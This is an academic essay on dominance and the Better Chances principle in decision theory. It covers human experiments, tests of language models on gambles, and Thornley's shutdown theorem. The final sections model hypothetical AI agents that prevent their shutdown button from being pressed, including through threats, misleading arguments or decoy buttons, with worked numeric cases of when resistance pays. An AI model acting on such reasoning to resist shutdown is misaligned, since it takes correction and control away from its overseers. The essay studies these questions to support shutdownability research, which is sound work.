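A person can sensibly avoid regret even when it would be unjustified, because unjustified feelings can still hurt. This answers the objection that regret is unreasonable in someone who chose the better odds, since she did nothing wrong. A better test of whether regret explains her preference is whether she would still choose the dominated lottery if she knew she would never learn what the other one paid. If she would, it is hard to see how fear of regret could be her reason.

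The wish to avoid regret cannot justify violating Better Chances in the simplest case, where both lotteries offer the same two prizes. A person has cause for regret when they get the worse prize and the other lottery would have given them the better one. That regret is equally large whichever lottery they chose, but it is less likely if they chose the one with the higher chance of the better prize, however the draws are linked.

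Fear of regret doesn't justify choosing G− over G+ either, and is a reason to choose G+. However we pair their tickets, G+ pays a small prize against a large one exactly as often as G− does. When the small prize is theirs, the holder of G− misses out on $84, while the holder of G+ misses out on at most $84. G− can also cause smaller regrets, such as winning $90 when G+ pays $96.

### The parent with one treat

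A parent has one treat and two children. She slightly prefers giving it to Abigail, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. This violates Better Chances, because she prefers the coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. Yet many people find her preference reasonable, and even admirable. The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in the 1960s, and Mark Machina later made it famous with a version about a mother.

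The usual reply is to redescribe the outcomes, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". The toss is then not a mixture of the two outright gifts, and the parent's preference doesn't conflict with the principle. Bradley's version explicitly allows this, since an outcome's desirability may depend partly on whether the action that led to it was fair, honourable or risky.

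If people could redescribe outcomes without limit, however, no choice would violate the principle. Even someone who chooses G− could say that she values winning $90 from a list with two large prizes. The philosopher John Broome proposes distinguishing outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This allows the principle to rule out some choices, but we have to decide what is worth caring about before we can apply it.

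We can also check whether a supposed value affects a person's other choices. A parent who cares about fairness should dislike a rigged coin, accept other fair methods such as taking turns, and refuse to toss again when the losing child asks. Someone who says she values the list with two large prizes should be willing to give up money for it after seeing that G+ pays at least as much on every ticket, but few people seem likely to do so.

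Redescribing outcomes to include how they came about also causes a technical problem. Thornley's Better Chances applies to any two lotteries mixed in any proportions, but some of those mixtures are impossible under the new descriptions. For example, "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be a sure thing, because a fair toss gives her brother an equal chance. The parent no longer violates the principle, but the principle also covers fewer of the choices she faces.

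### Preferential gaps

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle in which preferential gaps cause trouble for dominance. Suppose you have no preference between a violin and a bicycle, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't give you one. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes holds a voucher for the violin and which holds one for the bicycle, then adds a dollar to the left box. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening because you can't see which prize the dollar sweetens.

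One box holds a violin and the other a bicycle, with an even chance of either arrangement. The left box dominates the right because it offers the same chance of each prize and also contains a dollar. But if you could see inside, you would have no preference between a violin with a dollar and a bicycle, or between a bicycle with a dollar and a violin. Since you know this in advance, why should you prefer the left box now?

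Hare favoured taking the dollar, and in 2018 Ralf Bader argued that dominance should guide choices even when some outcomes can't be ranked. Dominance does seem the better guide here. If you were indifferent between the contents in both cases, you would be judging them equally good in each case, and so the boxes would be equally good overall. You make no such judgment when you can't rank the contents, so being unable to rank them in either case gives you little reason to ignore the extra dollar.

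Better Chances alone doesn't rank the boxes, because they mix different pairs of prizes. The two-way version also forbids anyone with a gap between X and Y to prefer one mixture of them to another, and the exploitation argument doesn't support this. Suppose someone has a gap between the violin and the bicycle but prefers an even chance of each to the bicycle. If she plans to choose the violin after heads and take the bicycle after tails, she can carry out the plan without acting against a preference.

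Gustafsson can rule out such cases only by assuming completeness, which he doubts arguments of this kind can establish. Without that assumption, the exploitation argument also can't rule out someone who prefers X to Y but has a preferential gap between two lotteries over them. The argument therefore supports a weaker principle than Thornley's: someone who prefers X to Y should not prefer the lottery with the lower chance of X.

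### Dominance with infinitely many outcomes

Dominance cannot generally be defended by deriving it from Savage's axioms, which many decision theorists regard as the foundation of expected utility. In *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (1993), Wakker proved that the axioms usually force an agent to be indifferent between some acts and others that are certain to turn out worse.

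Suppose a lottery picks a positive whole number n so evenly that every number has probability zero. One act pays $1/n and another pays $1/(n + 1), so the first always pays more. But for any amount above zero, both acts have probability one of paying less, because only finitely many numbers give a payment that large. Both acts therefore have the same expected utility as receiving nothing, and an agent who follows Savage's axioms would be willing to give up a guaranteed win and receive nothing in return.

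This happens because Savage's probabilities need not be countably additive, so countably many events can each have probability zero but together have probability one. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) calls the result "not very much dominance", because the gap between the two payoffs is certain to be smaller than any positive amount you name. Stinchcombe solves this by enlarging the set of possible states so that probabilities become countably additive. The two acts then differ only on states with a total probability of zero.

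More recently, the post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* extended the result from particular examples to every probability measure that satisfies Savage's axioms. The proof needs an extra assumption from set theory when there are uncountably many states. The post considers two ways to avoid the result, either letting agents assign probabilities only to some sets of states or weakening the axioms.

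These results weaken the claim that coherent agents automatically respect dominance, but they don't make it reasonable to choose G−. Wakker notes that strict dominance still follows from the axioms for acts with finitely many outcomes, and that weak dominance always holds, so the agent never strictly prefers a dominated act. The results don't undermine Better Chances either, because expected utility still ranks mixtures of two acts by the chance of the better one.

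### Buchak's defence of caution

Buchak accepts stochastic dominance but rejects betweenness, and so rejects Better Chances for lotteries. On her view, a rational person has to assign a value to each outcome and a probability to each way things might go, and also decide how much the prospect of doing well can make up for the risk of doing badly. Two people who agree on the value and probability of every outcome may therefore still reasonably disagree about how much security to give up for a chance of doing better.

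On this view, the value of a lottery depends on its outcomes taken together, so the cautious agent minds losing a guarantee. Expected utility theory rules out this reasoning because it implies that the value of a swap in one part of a lottery doesn't depend on the rest.

The main objection to her position is the exploitation argument. Machina replies that such arguments are circular, and *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this reply compelling. The exploitation argument depends on the assumption that, once the coin lands heads, the agent must compare $10 with X as if tails had never been possible. But someone who cares about the whole lottery can treat the $10 she would have received after tails as still relevant. She stays for the toss, takes $10 after heads as planned, and loses nothing.

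In Machina's story, a mother prefers tossing a coin to decide which child gets a treat over simply giving it to Abigail. The coin favours Abigail, and her brother asks for another toss, citing their mother's preference. The mother can fairly tell him that he had his chance. If past risks never mattered, she would have no answer and would have to keep tossing.

Economists disagree about what consistent planning requires. Under Machina's assumptions, it puts no restriction on preferences. Under Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto's assumptions, it requires betweenness, and under Peter Hammond's, it requires expected utility. They disagree mainly about how far past risks may affect present choices.

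*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the exploitation argument fails. If a person values some prospects for their own sake, and not just for their possible outcomes, then losing money doesn't show that she failed by her own standards, because the money may have bought her a prospect she wanted. If she cares only about outcomes, her risk attitudes are just means to an end, and she can set them aside when following a plan would serve her better.

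This is more convincing for the parent than for someone gambling alone. The losing child has an interest in having had a chance, but nobody benefits when a gambler turns down X after heads because of what would have happened after tails. She would accept the same gamble if there had been no toss. Still, her plan gives her the guaranteed $10 she wanted, so sticking to it may be odd, but it isn't self-defeating. The argument therefore shows that someone who violates Better Chances must pay to avoid some choices or be willing to act on old plans, but it doesn't show that nobody could reasonably accept this.

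### Whether facts about people can count against a norm

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that experiments are relevant to norms because Savage's argument for expected utility relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. A common view is that experiments are irrelevant, since people's errors don't make the errors correct. Shafer also holds that people often construct their preferences while thinking about a problem instead of consulting ones they already have. Calculating expected utility is then one way to argue about what to do, by comparing the problem with a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. The comparison is sometimes helpful, but another argument can be better. In the chapter version, *Savage Revisited* (1988), Shafer adds that treating expected utility as the only norm has begun to hold back other methods of judgment.

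The display experiments support Shafer's account of preferences, because many people seem to have no settled preference between G+ and G− until they see a particular display. But someone still constructing a preference can compare the gambles ticket by ticket, which gives her a reason to choose G+. Shafer's point is a stronger objection to Better Chances for lotteries. If the comparison with a game of chance leaves out something she cares about, such as fairness, she has a reason to reject the comparison.

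Dietrich and colleagues discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal that a way of behaving is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. On this definition, the revision experiments test the norm directly, and the Bonn participants who understood dominance and still rejected it were not irrational. But the definition also makes rationality depend on how persuasive the analysis was and whether the person was tired or stubborn when she saw it.

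Kahneman and Tversky took violations of dominance to be errors that people normally correct when they notice them. Dietrich and colleagues accept that people can correct themselves in this way, and that Savage did. But he did it by looking at the problem differently, without starting from a belief about what rationality required. They deny that his example entitles researchers to identify other people's errors for them. This suggests that before calling a choice an error, researchers should be able to point to something that went wrong in the person's thinking, rather than just show that the choice breaks an axiom. They can do that for most choices of G−, but not for most choices of mixtures.

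### Which violations these arguments excuse

None of the arguments justifies choosing G− on the basis of how its branches look. Regret favours G+, fairness isn't involved, and preferential gaps are unlikely between sums of money. Buchak's theory also requires choosing G+. Someone who understands all this can still prefer G− without contradicting herself, but her only reason would be that she likes it.

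Regret could excuse some of the dominated choices in Bonn, but only for people who would learn what the other lottery paid, would mind if it paid more than theirs, and accept that their preferences may therefore depend on which other options are available. Regret doesn't excuse choosing worse odds of the same prize.

Mixing is the hardest case. Fairness excuses the parent's mixing, but it doesn't apply to students who mix cash lotteries for themselves. Mixing that comes from a preferential gap needs no excuse, because it doesn't violate Better Chances. Buchak's defence of caution excuses a dislike of mixtures, but not the taste for them that Prelec and McGranaghan and colleagues found. When r curves like p², a mixture can't be worth more than its better part. The chance of each improvement in the mixture is the average of its chances in the two parts, weighted by their shares, and r of an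 average is never more than the average of the r's. Buchak's formula allows a taste for mixtures if r gives extra weight to small chances, but a person who weights chances that way is hopeful, not cautious. Defending that person's preference would require a separate defence of hope, along with Machina's reply to protect them from exploitation.

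## Tests on language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, can also choose between gambles. No published study appears to have tested them on Birnbaum's gambles, or on any others in which merging branches hides the dominance. On simpler choices, the newest models do much better than older ones, apparently because they calculate average payoffs.

### Better and worse options

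In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investments, given only each one's average return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary). The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In some pairs, one investment had both a higher average return and a lower standard deviation. All 12 models got perfect scores on these pairs, and the seven with public weights each faced 680 such prompts.

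To get a perfect score, a model only had to be more likely to choose the better investment after Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options, so it could still sometimes choose the worse one. They conclude that the models respect stochastic dominance, but the better investment need not dominate in the first-order sense. Suppose one investment has an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an average return of 9% and a standard deviation of 20%. If returns follow a bell curve, the second has a 6% chance of returning more than 40%, compared with about 0.1% for the first. Someone who wants a chance at a very high return could choose the second without violating first-order dominance.

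*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) includes a stricter test, in an experiment designed to measure caution. Models chose between a sure sum and an even chance of two prizes, one 50% below the gamble's average payoff and the other 50% above it. The sure sum rose from the smaller prize to the larger in 41 steps, and each model answered 50 times at every step. When the sure sum equals the smaller prize, taking it violates both dominance and Better Chances, because the gamble pays at least as much and may pay more. Even the most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 5, switched to the sure sum only when it was within about 24% of the average payoff, so the models must usually have chosen the gamble when the sure sum was lowest.

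*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models' choices follow Better Chances. Models estimated their chance of completing a contract successfully and decided whether to accept it. A model with transitive preferences would violate Better Chances if it accepted a contract when it estimated a 50% chance of success but rejected one with the same payoffs when it estimated 60%. The models rarely made choices like these. They quite consistently accepted contracts when their estimate was above some threshold and rejected them when it was below.

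Budget-line tasks are less informative about dominance because the usual consistency score doesn't detect dominance violations unless researchers add mirror images of the decisions, as Choi and colleagues did with their Dutch participants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used such a task, in which four models divided 25 budgets per simulation between two equally likely accounts.

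### Reasoning and expected value

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles, varied the order and whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and asked each model about each version ten times. They then correlated the choices with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, below 0.5 for leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The human figure is probably so low because the gambles were of a kind that leads people to depart from expected utility.

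The difference seems to come from training in mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's choices were much closer to the ideal agent's than those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conversational model from the same family. Asking conversational models for a mathematical explanation did not make up for the lack of this training, and often helped less than asking for a single sentence.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models obeyed the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned first. One of these axioms was independence, which implies Better Chances, so the result is indirect evidence that reasoning helps models satisfy that principle. The study did not test Better Chances separately.

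Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar trend across generations of OpenAI models. They offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk neutral. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives the share of trials in which models took a gamble whose average payoff was lower than the sure option. It was 54% for GPT-4o mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3% for GPT-5.2. (A gamble with a lower average payoff need not be dominated.)

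Results from before 2025 were more mixed. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that models behaved neither entirely like people nor entirely like ideal economic agents. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models chose almost perfectly when they reasoned step by step, but sometimes ignored the probabilities when they didn't. An agent that ignores probabilities violates even the simplest form of Better Chances, because it can't prefer a higher chance of the better prize.

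A model that always maximises the average payoff satisfies both dominance and Better Chances. It would choose G+ over G− because G+ has the higher average payoff, even without detecting the dominance. But models that calculate in one setting may not do so in another. In the experiment with sure sums, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when the gamble's average payoff was $10, but would give up about 8% of the average to avoid the risk when it was $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. This growing caution is compatible with Better Chances, but it means the models are not simply maximising the average payoff.

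*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory describes how Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, ranks gambles with three outcomes. This doesn't establish a violation of Better Chances, since weighted utility also departs from expected utility but satisfies the principle. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the model's indifference curves bend.

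### Published problems in the training data

A model's training data may include accounts of the experiment it is being tested on. Accounts of Birnbaum's gambles describe both what people usually choose and why it is a mistake, so they could push a model's answers toward either the usual choice or the correct one. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

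Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how such knowledge can affect choices between gambles. He gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a textbook problem in which people tend to take the sure option when the outcomes are described as gains and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. The rate at which the model chose the sure option differed by only 2 percentage points between the two versions. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference rose to 62 points, compared with about 50 in people.

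The difference was even larger, at 79 points, in a scenario that Bose had invented, so the model was not just repeating a memorised answer. It may have learned how framing experiments usually turn out and answered to match, or it may have taken the experiment's name as an instruction. The result comes from one model and one pair of scenarios, but it suggests that a good test should use new gambles and leave out the name.

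### Order, wording and repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities calculated from internal scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If d is answer A's score minus answer B's, and T is the temperature, the odds of A over B are e^(d/T) to 1.

If a model gives the dominating gamble odds of 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, it will choose the dominated gamble 25% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 9 to 1 and the violation rate falls to 10%, although the model's internal scores are the same. Violation rates for models are therefore hard to compare unless researchers report the temperature.

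The order of the options can matter too. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster report that this bias affected choices only when the options were identical or nearly so. Since G+ and G− differ by only 40 cents on average, position might matter there. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to about a 15-fold change.

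Mikaelson and colleagues found much less of this instability in most newer models. The table shows the change, in tokens, in the sure amount that a model treated as equal in value to the gamble. The rewording figures exclude the most variable fifth of the versions.

| Model | Standard deviation between repeated runs | Change when the order was swapped | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
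| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers here mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models, although the researchers describe it as the most stable. The rewordings included replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". Splitting a branch also changes the description without changing the odds, which gives some reason to expect the three steadier models to be unaffected by it. But the gamble in this test had only two branches, so its average is much easier to calculate than the averages of Birnbaum's gambles.

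### Answers and actions

A language model's answers to quiz questions about gambles are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent. Tak and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, when it had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. This reasoning casts doubt on whether the model preferred more money, even though its final answer suggests that it did.

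*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) raises a similar doubt about seven models. A single ranking of outcomes for each model and topic correctly predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for testing. But as the title indicates, preferences measured this way can fail to motivate the models' behavior.

Agents also rarely see exact probabilities. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of past payoffs, all the leading models chose less like the ideal agent. The change was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. An agent that estimates the odds wrongly could satisfy Better Chances by its own estimates and still choose the worse gamble.

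### Whether models inherit human violations

A language model could learn to violate stochastic dominance from people at two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that biases in the ratings become part of the reward, so models reproduce or amplify them.

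Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found some support for this in models from 2024 and earlier. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. But on ten questions about beliefs, newer models were more accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Bini and colleagues suggest that human ratings made the preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved the beliefs.

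If the same division holds for current models, they should mostly avoid G−, which people seem to choose because they misjudge the odds. They might still share the human taste for mixtures, which doesn't depend on a misjudgment. But the later results on reasoning models count against a general trend towards human-like preferences. Ge and colleagues also compared open models at successive stages of fine-tuning, and found that the stage that trains on preferences between answers had no systematic effect.

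Researchers have found signs of influence from both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found intransitive choices only in versions fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that a model's pattern of biases depended more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning data. These findings are compatible, because fine-tuning could bring out tendencies that a model acquired earlier. Neither result is about dominance, and human raters probably see few gambles with merged branches. If a model chooses G−, it has more likely picked up a general habit, such as favouring the option with more good outcomes, than copied people's choices between such gambles.

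Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. Similar training might remove violations of dominance, though it could also teach a model to pass tests of dominance without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

### A test with Birnbaum's gambles

Testing current models on Birnbaum's problems would be cheap. To avoid the published numbers, researchers could apply his recipe to a new root gamble, such as an 88% chance of $71 and a 12% chance of $9:

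| | Dominating gamble | Dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $71 | 88% | 82% |
| $67 | 0% | 6% |
| $11 | 6% | 0% |
| $9 | 6% | 12% |

The dominating gamble pays 36 cents more on average. The TAX model, with the same settings as before, values it at about $33 and the dominated gamble at about $46, so a model that weights branches as people seem to do should choose the dominated one. (The actual prompt should list only the three branches that each gamble has, because the table's matching rows make the comparison easier.)

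Researchers should test each model on every pair in merged and split form, in both orders, and with and without reasoning before the answer. A model that chooses the dominated gamble only in merged form shows the human pattern. Fifty new pairs with four runs each would be more useful than 200 runs on one pair, which mostly measure how much the model's answer to one question varies. Researchers should also ask the model which gamble is more likely to do better, in a separate conversation from the choice so that it can't adjust one answer to match the other.

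A model that always chooses the dominating gamble may only be comparing averages. To check this, researchers could replace the four sums with prizes that have no obvious numerical value, such as holidays the model has already ranked. The same gamble would still dominate, but the model would have no stated sums to average.

Better Chances for lotteries needs its own test. Researchers could offer a model two lotteries and several mixtures of them, as Prelec did, and check whether it strictly prefers any mixture to both of its parts. They should let the model express indifference or decline to rank the options, so that they don't mistake a preferential gap for a preference for mixtures. They could also give the model a task as an agent that involves the same odds, such as choosing between two suppliers based on their delivery records, and check whether its choices match its earlier answers.

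## What follows for the shutdown theorem

Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can interfere with its own shutdown button. The proof uses Better Chances in only one step, to compare different chances of the button being pressed. How much the human evidence matters therefore depends on whether a capable agent might violate the principle in that comparison, and on how it would then behave.

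### The First Theorem

The agent can take one of three actions:

- **Leave:** It leaves the button alone, and expects people to press it with probability g.
- **Prevent:** It tries to stop them, which lowers the probability to f.
- **Cause:** It tries to bring about a press, which raises the probability to h.

If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it carries on. Its action affects only the chance of a press. Let P be the lottery over outcomes after a press and U the lottery over outcomes without one. Leave gives the mixture gP + (1 − g)U, and the other actions give the same mixture with f or h in place of g.

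According to the theorem, an agent that meets the six conditions in the table will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U. The last column gives Thornley's view of what we could gain by training an agent to violate each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley on giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available | Shows some promise, but a known design of this kind has several failures |
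| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now | An agent that didn't think one step ahead would hardly be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | Perhaps feasible, but it is hard to see how it would help |
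| Transitivity | Liking X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, means liking X at least as much as Z | Perhaps feasible, but it is hard to see how it would help |
| Better Chances | Preferring X to Y goes with preferring a higher chance of X in place of Y | The agent would not act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty |

The proof for an agent that prefers U to P runs as follows:

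1. What happens after a press is the same under all three actions, except for the record of which action the agent chose. The agent doesn't care about that record, so the two indifference conditions make it indifferent among the three versions of P. The same goes for U.
2. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers U to P under one action, it does so under all three.
3. Since f is lower than g, **Better Chances** implies that the agent prefers fP + (1 − f)U to gP + (1 − g)U.
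4. By Backward Induction, the agent takes these mixtures to be what Prevent and Leave offer. It therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, and by the same reasoning it prefers Prevent to Cause.

Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one, so this agent always chooses Prevent. The proof for an agent that prefers P is symmetric.

Step 3 uses Better Chances in only one direction, from a preference between two lotteries to a preference between their mixtures, and for only one pair of lotteries. But the condition covers every pair, so the theorem would not apply to an agent that violated Better Chances only for some unusual cash gambles. That agent could still respond to the shutdown button exactly as the theorem predicts.

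### Thornley's two questions

For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable, meaning that it shuts down when we want it to. No condition gets a clear yes to both questions.

The obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, by penalising it whenever it blocks someone's access. But an agent can also prevent a press by making threats, giving misleading arguments or building a decoy button, and it might learn to avoid only the methods that developers had penalised. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a large gain, and another of Thornley's theorems shows why this is a serious worry. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after a day in which it discovers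 nothing. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it will give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown tonight. Useful agents need this sort of patience, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to interfere with the button.

Thornley's remark about Better Chances concerns only usefulness. The human evidence bears on that remark, but to judge whether violating Better Chances would help, we have to work out what the agent would do about the shutdown button.

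### The argument from human violations

The experiments suggest an objection that neither Thornley nor Thorstad, a recent critic of the theorem, raises. People are capable agents, yet most of them choose G− over G+, and even specialists in decision making often choose dominated gambles. Three-quarters of Prelec's students violated Better Chances directly by preferring a mixture to both of its parts, though these Harvard undergraduates were surely capable of minimally sensible action. If human intelligence doesn't require satisfying Better Chances, artificial intelligence may not either, especially in systems that learn from human writing and ratings. The theorem would then give us no reason to expect such systems to interfere with their shutdown buttons.

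The human violations are a good argument that an agent can be competent without satisfying Better Chances everywhere. They are a much weaker argument that advanced AI agents will violate the principle in choices about the shutdown button, and they give no reason to think that a violation would keep those agents from trying to influence whether the button is pressed.

One difficulty is that Birnbaum's gambles mislead people because the branches have different prizes and probabilities, whereas every action at the button has the same two branches, a press and no press, with different chances. When the results are fixed prizes, people seldom choose the worse odds unless the odds are hard to work out.

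However, P and U are themselves lotteries, and Prelec's students, who saw the mixture as a single list of prizes, violated Better Chances when choosing between lotteries. Camerer and Ho found less systematic violations when participants saw a mixture as a lottery over other lotteries. Thornley's agent sees its options in roughly this way, since it first works out what would happen if the button were pressed and if it were not, and then considers how likely each is. The evidence from G− therefore has little bearing on the button, while the evidence on mixtures is more relevant but still indirect.

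Violations that depend on the display also don't produce reliable behaviour. An agent whose choice between G− and G+ changed with the display, as many people's does, might leave its button alone when it thinks about the future in broad terms, but prevent the button from being pressed when it lists the possibilities in more detail. Its developers would need to know how it will behave under every description it might use, including ones it comes up with itself.

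Developers also have a reason to train such violations away. Suppose an agent has to choose between two couriers who charge the same price, one with a 90% chance of delivering on time and the other with an 80% chance. If it picks the less reliable courier, it earns less reward on average, so training will tend to correct it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) makes a similar argument about an agent that fetches coffee. If the user doesn't care which of two identical cups the agent brings, bribing the barista to raise the chance of getting a particular one wastes the user's money, and training will discourage the bribe.

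This pressure favours only better chances of whatever developers reward, which may differ from what the agent comes to prefer, and it acts only on situations that occur in training. Still, the newest language models mostly choose by average payoff in simple gambles, as we would expect if training has this effect. Developers could try to preserve a violation only in choices about the button, but that would be another way of training the agent not to interfere, and they would again have to worry whether the lesson was general and strong enough.

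The argument is most convincing for agents that violate Better Chances without making a mistake. An agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory can understand the odds perfectly and still dislike a mixture, so better reasoning wouldn't remove the violation. Developers might want some of this caution in an agent that manages a pension fund or a power grid. We therefore can't assume that every capable agent will satisfy Better Chances, though an agent that violates it isn't necessarily safer.

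### A cautious agent at the button

Consider the risk-weighted agent from earlier, which counts a chance p of an improvement as p². Suppose that after a press it gets a utility of 1 for sure, and that without a press it has an even chance of 0 or 4.4. It values these at 1 and 1.1, so it prefers the button unpressed. If it satisfied Better Chances, it would choose Prevent. Its actual values are:

| Action | Chance of a press | Value to the agent |
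|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 70% | 0.799 |
| Leave | 80% | 0.844 |
| Cause | 95% | 0.953 |

The agent would most like to be certain that nobody will press the button, but no action offers that, so it chooses Cause, the action that brings it closest to a guaranteed utility of 1. The theorem's prediction fails, but the agent still interferes with the button. An agent that shuts itself down whenever its prospects look uncertain would also not be very useful.

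The same agent becomes dangerous if it gets better at preventing a press. If Prevent lowers the chance of a press to 5% and nothing else changes, Prevent is worth about 1.043, more than either alternative, so the agent resists shutdown. Its violation of Better Chances stops it from resisting only when resistance would probably fail.

Whatever the numbers, the risk-weighted agent never prefers Leave to both other actions, because it never values a mixture of two actions above the better of the two. Leave is equivalent to a mixture of Prevent and Cause, since its chance of a press always lies between theirs. In the table, a 60% chance of Prevent and a 40% chance of Cause give the same 80% chance of a press as Leave.

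An agent that likes mixtures can prefer Leave. Take the model of "upside potential" that McGranaghan and colleagues proposed, with the same settings as before. Suppose a press gives the agent $15 for sure, and no press gives it a 50% chance of $39 (the dollars stand for whatever it cares about). It values these at about 25.9 and 26.6, so it prefers the button unpressed, but what it likes best is a chance of a press of about 29%. Its choice then depends on how likely people are to press the button if it does nothing:

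| Chance of a press under Prevent, Leave and Cause | Values | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 26.67, 26.73, 26.57 | Leave |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 26.73, 26.57, 26.12 | Prevent |
| 5%, 10%, 30% | 26.63, 26.67, 26.73 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only when people are about as likely to press it as the agent wants. When they become more likely to press it, perhaps because they have noticed something wrong, the agent resists.

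This problem affects every agent that gives up Better Chances and keeps the other five conditions. Suppose people will press the button with probability 30%, and Prevent would lower that to 20%. An agent that prefers Leave must prefer the 30% chance to the 20% chance. Now suppose the possible futures are the same, but people will press with probability 20%, and Cause would raise that to 30%. An agent that prefers Leave must now have the opposite preference. The other conditions rule out having both preferences, so no such agent can prefer Leave in every situation. At most, it could lack a preference between different chances of a press. It might then choose not to interfere because interfering uses resources.

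### Giving up completeness

Thornley's own proposal is also meant to produce an agent that won't sacrifice anything to change its chance of shutdown, but it does this by dropping completeness. Completeness matters, even though it isn't one of the First Theorem's six conditions, because the theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about the button, and another of Thornley's theorems shows that useful agents with complete preferences usually have one.

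Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts and then shuts down either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent's preferences are complete, having no preference between two outcomes means being indifferent between them. One extra fact on either side then creates a preference, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed. An agent with preferential gaps can lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer for each shutdown time.

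Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a full history of states and actions, and its length is the time until shutdown. "Preference" here means reliable choice, so an agent that sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other has no preference between them.

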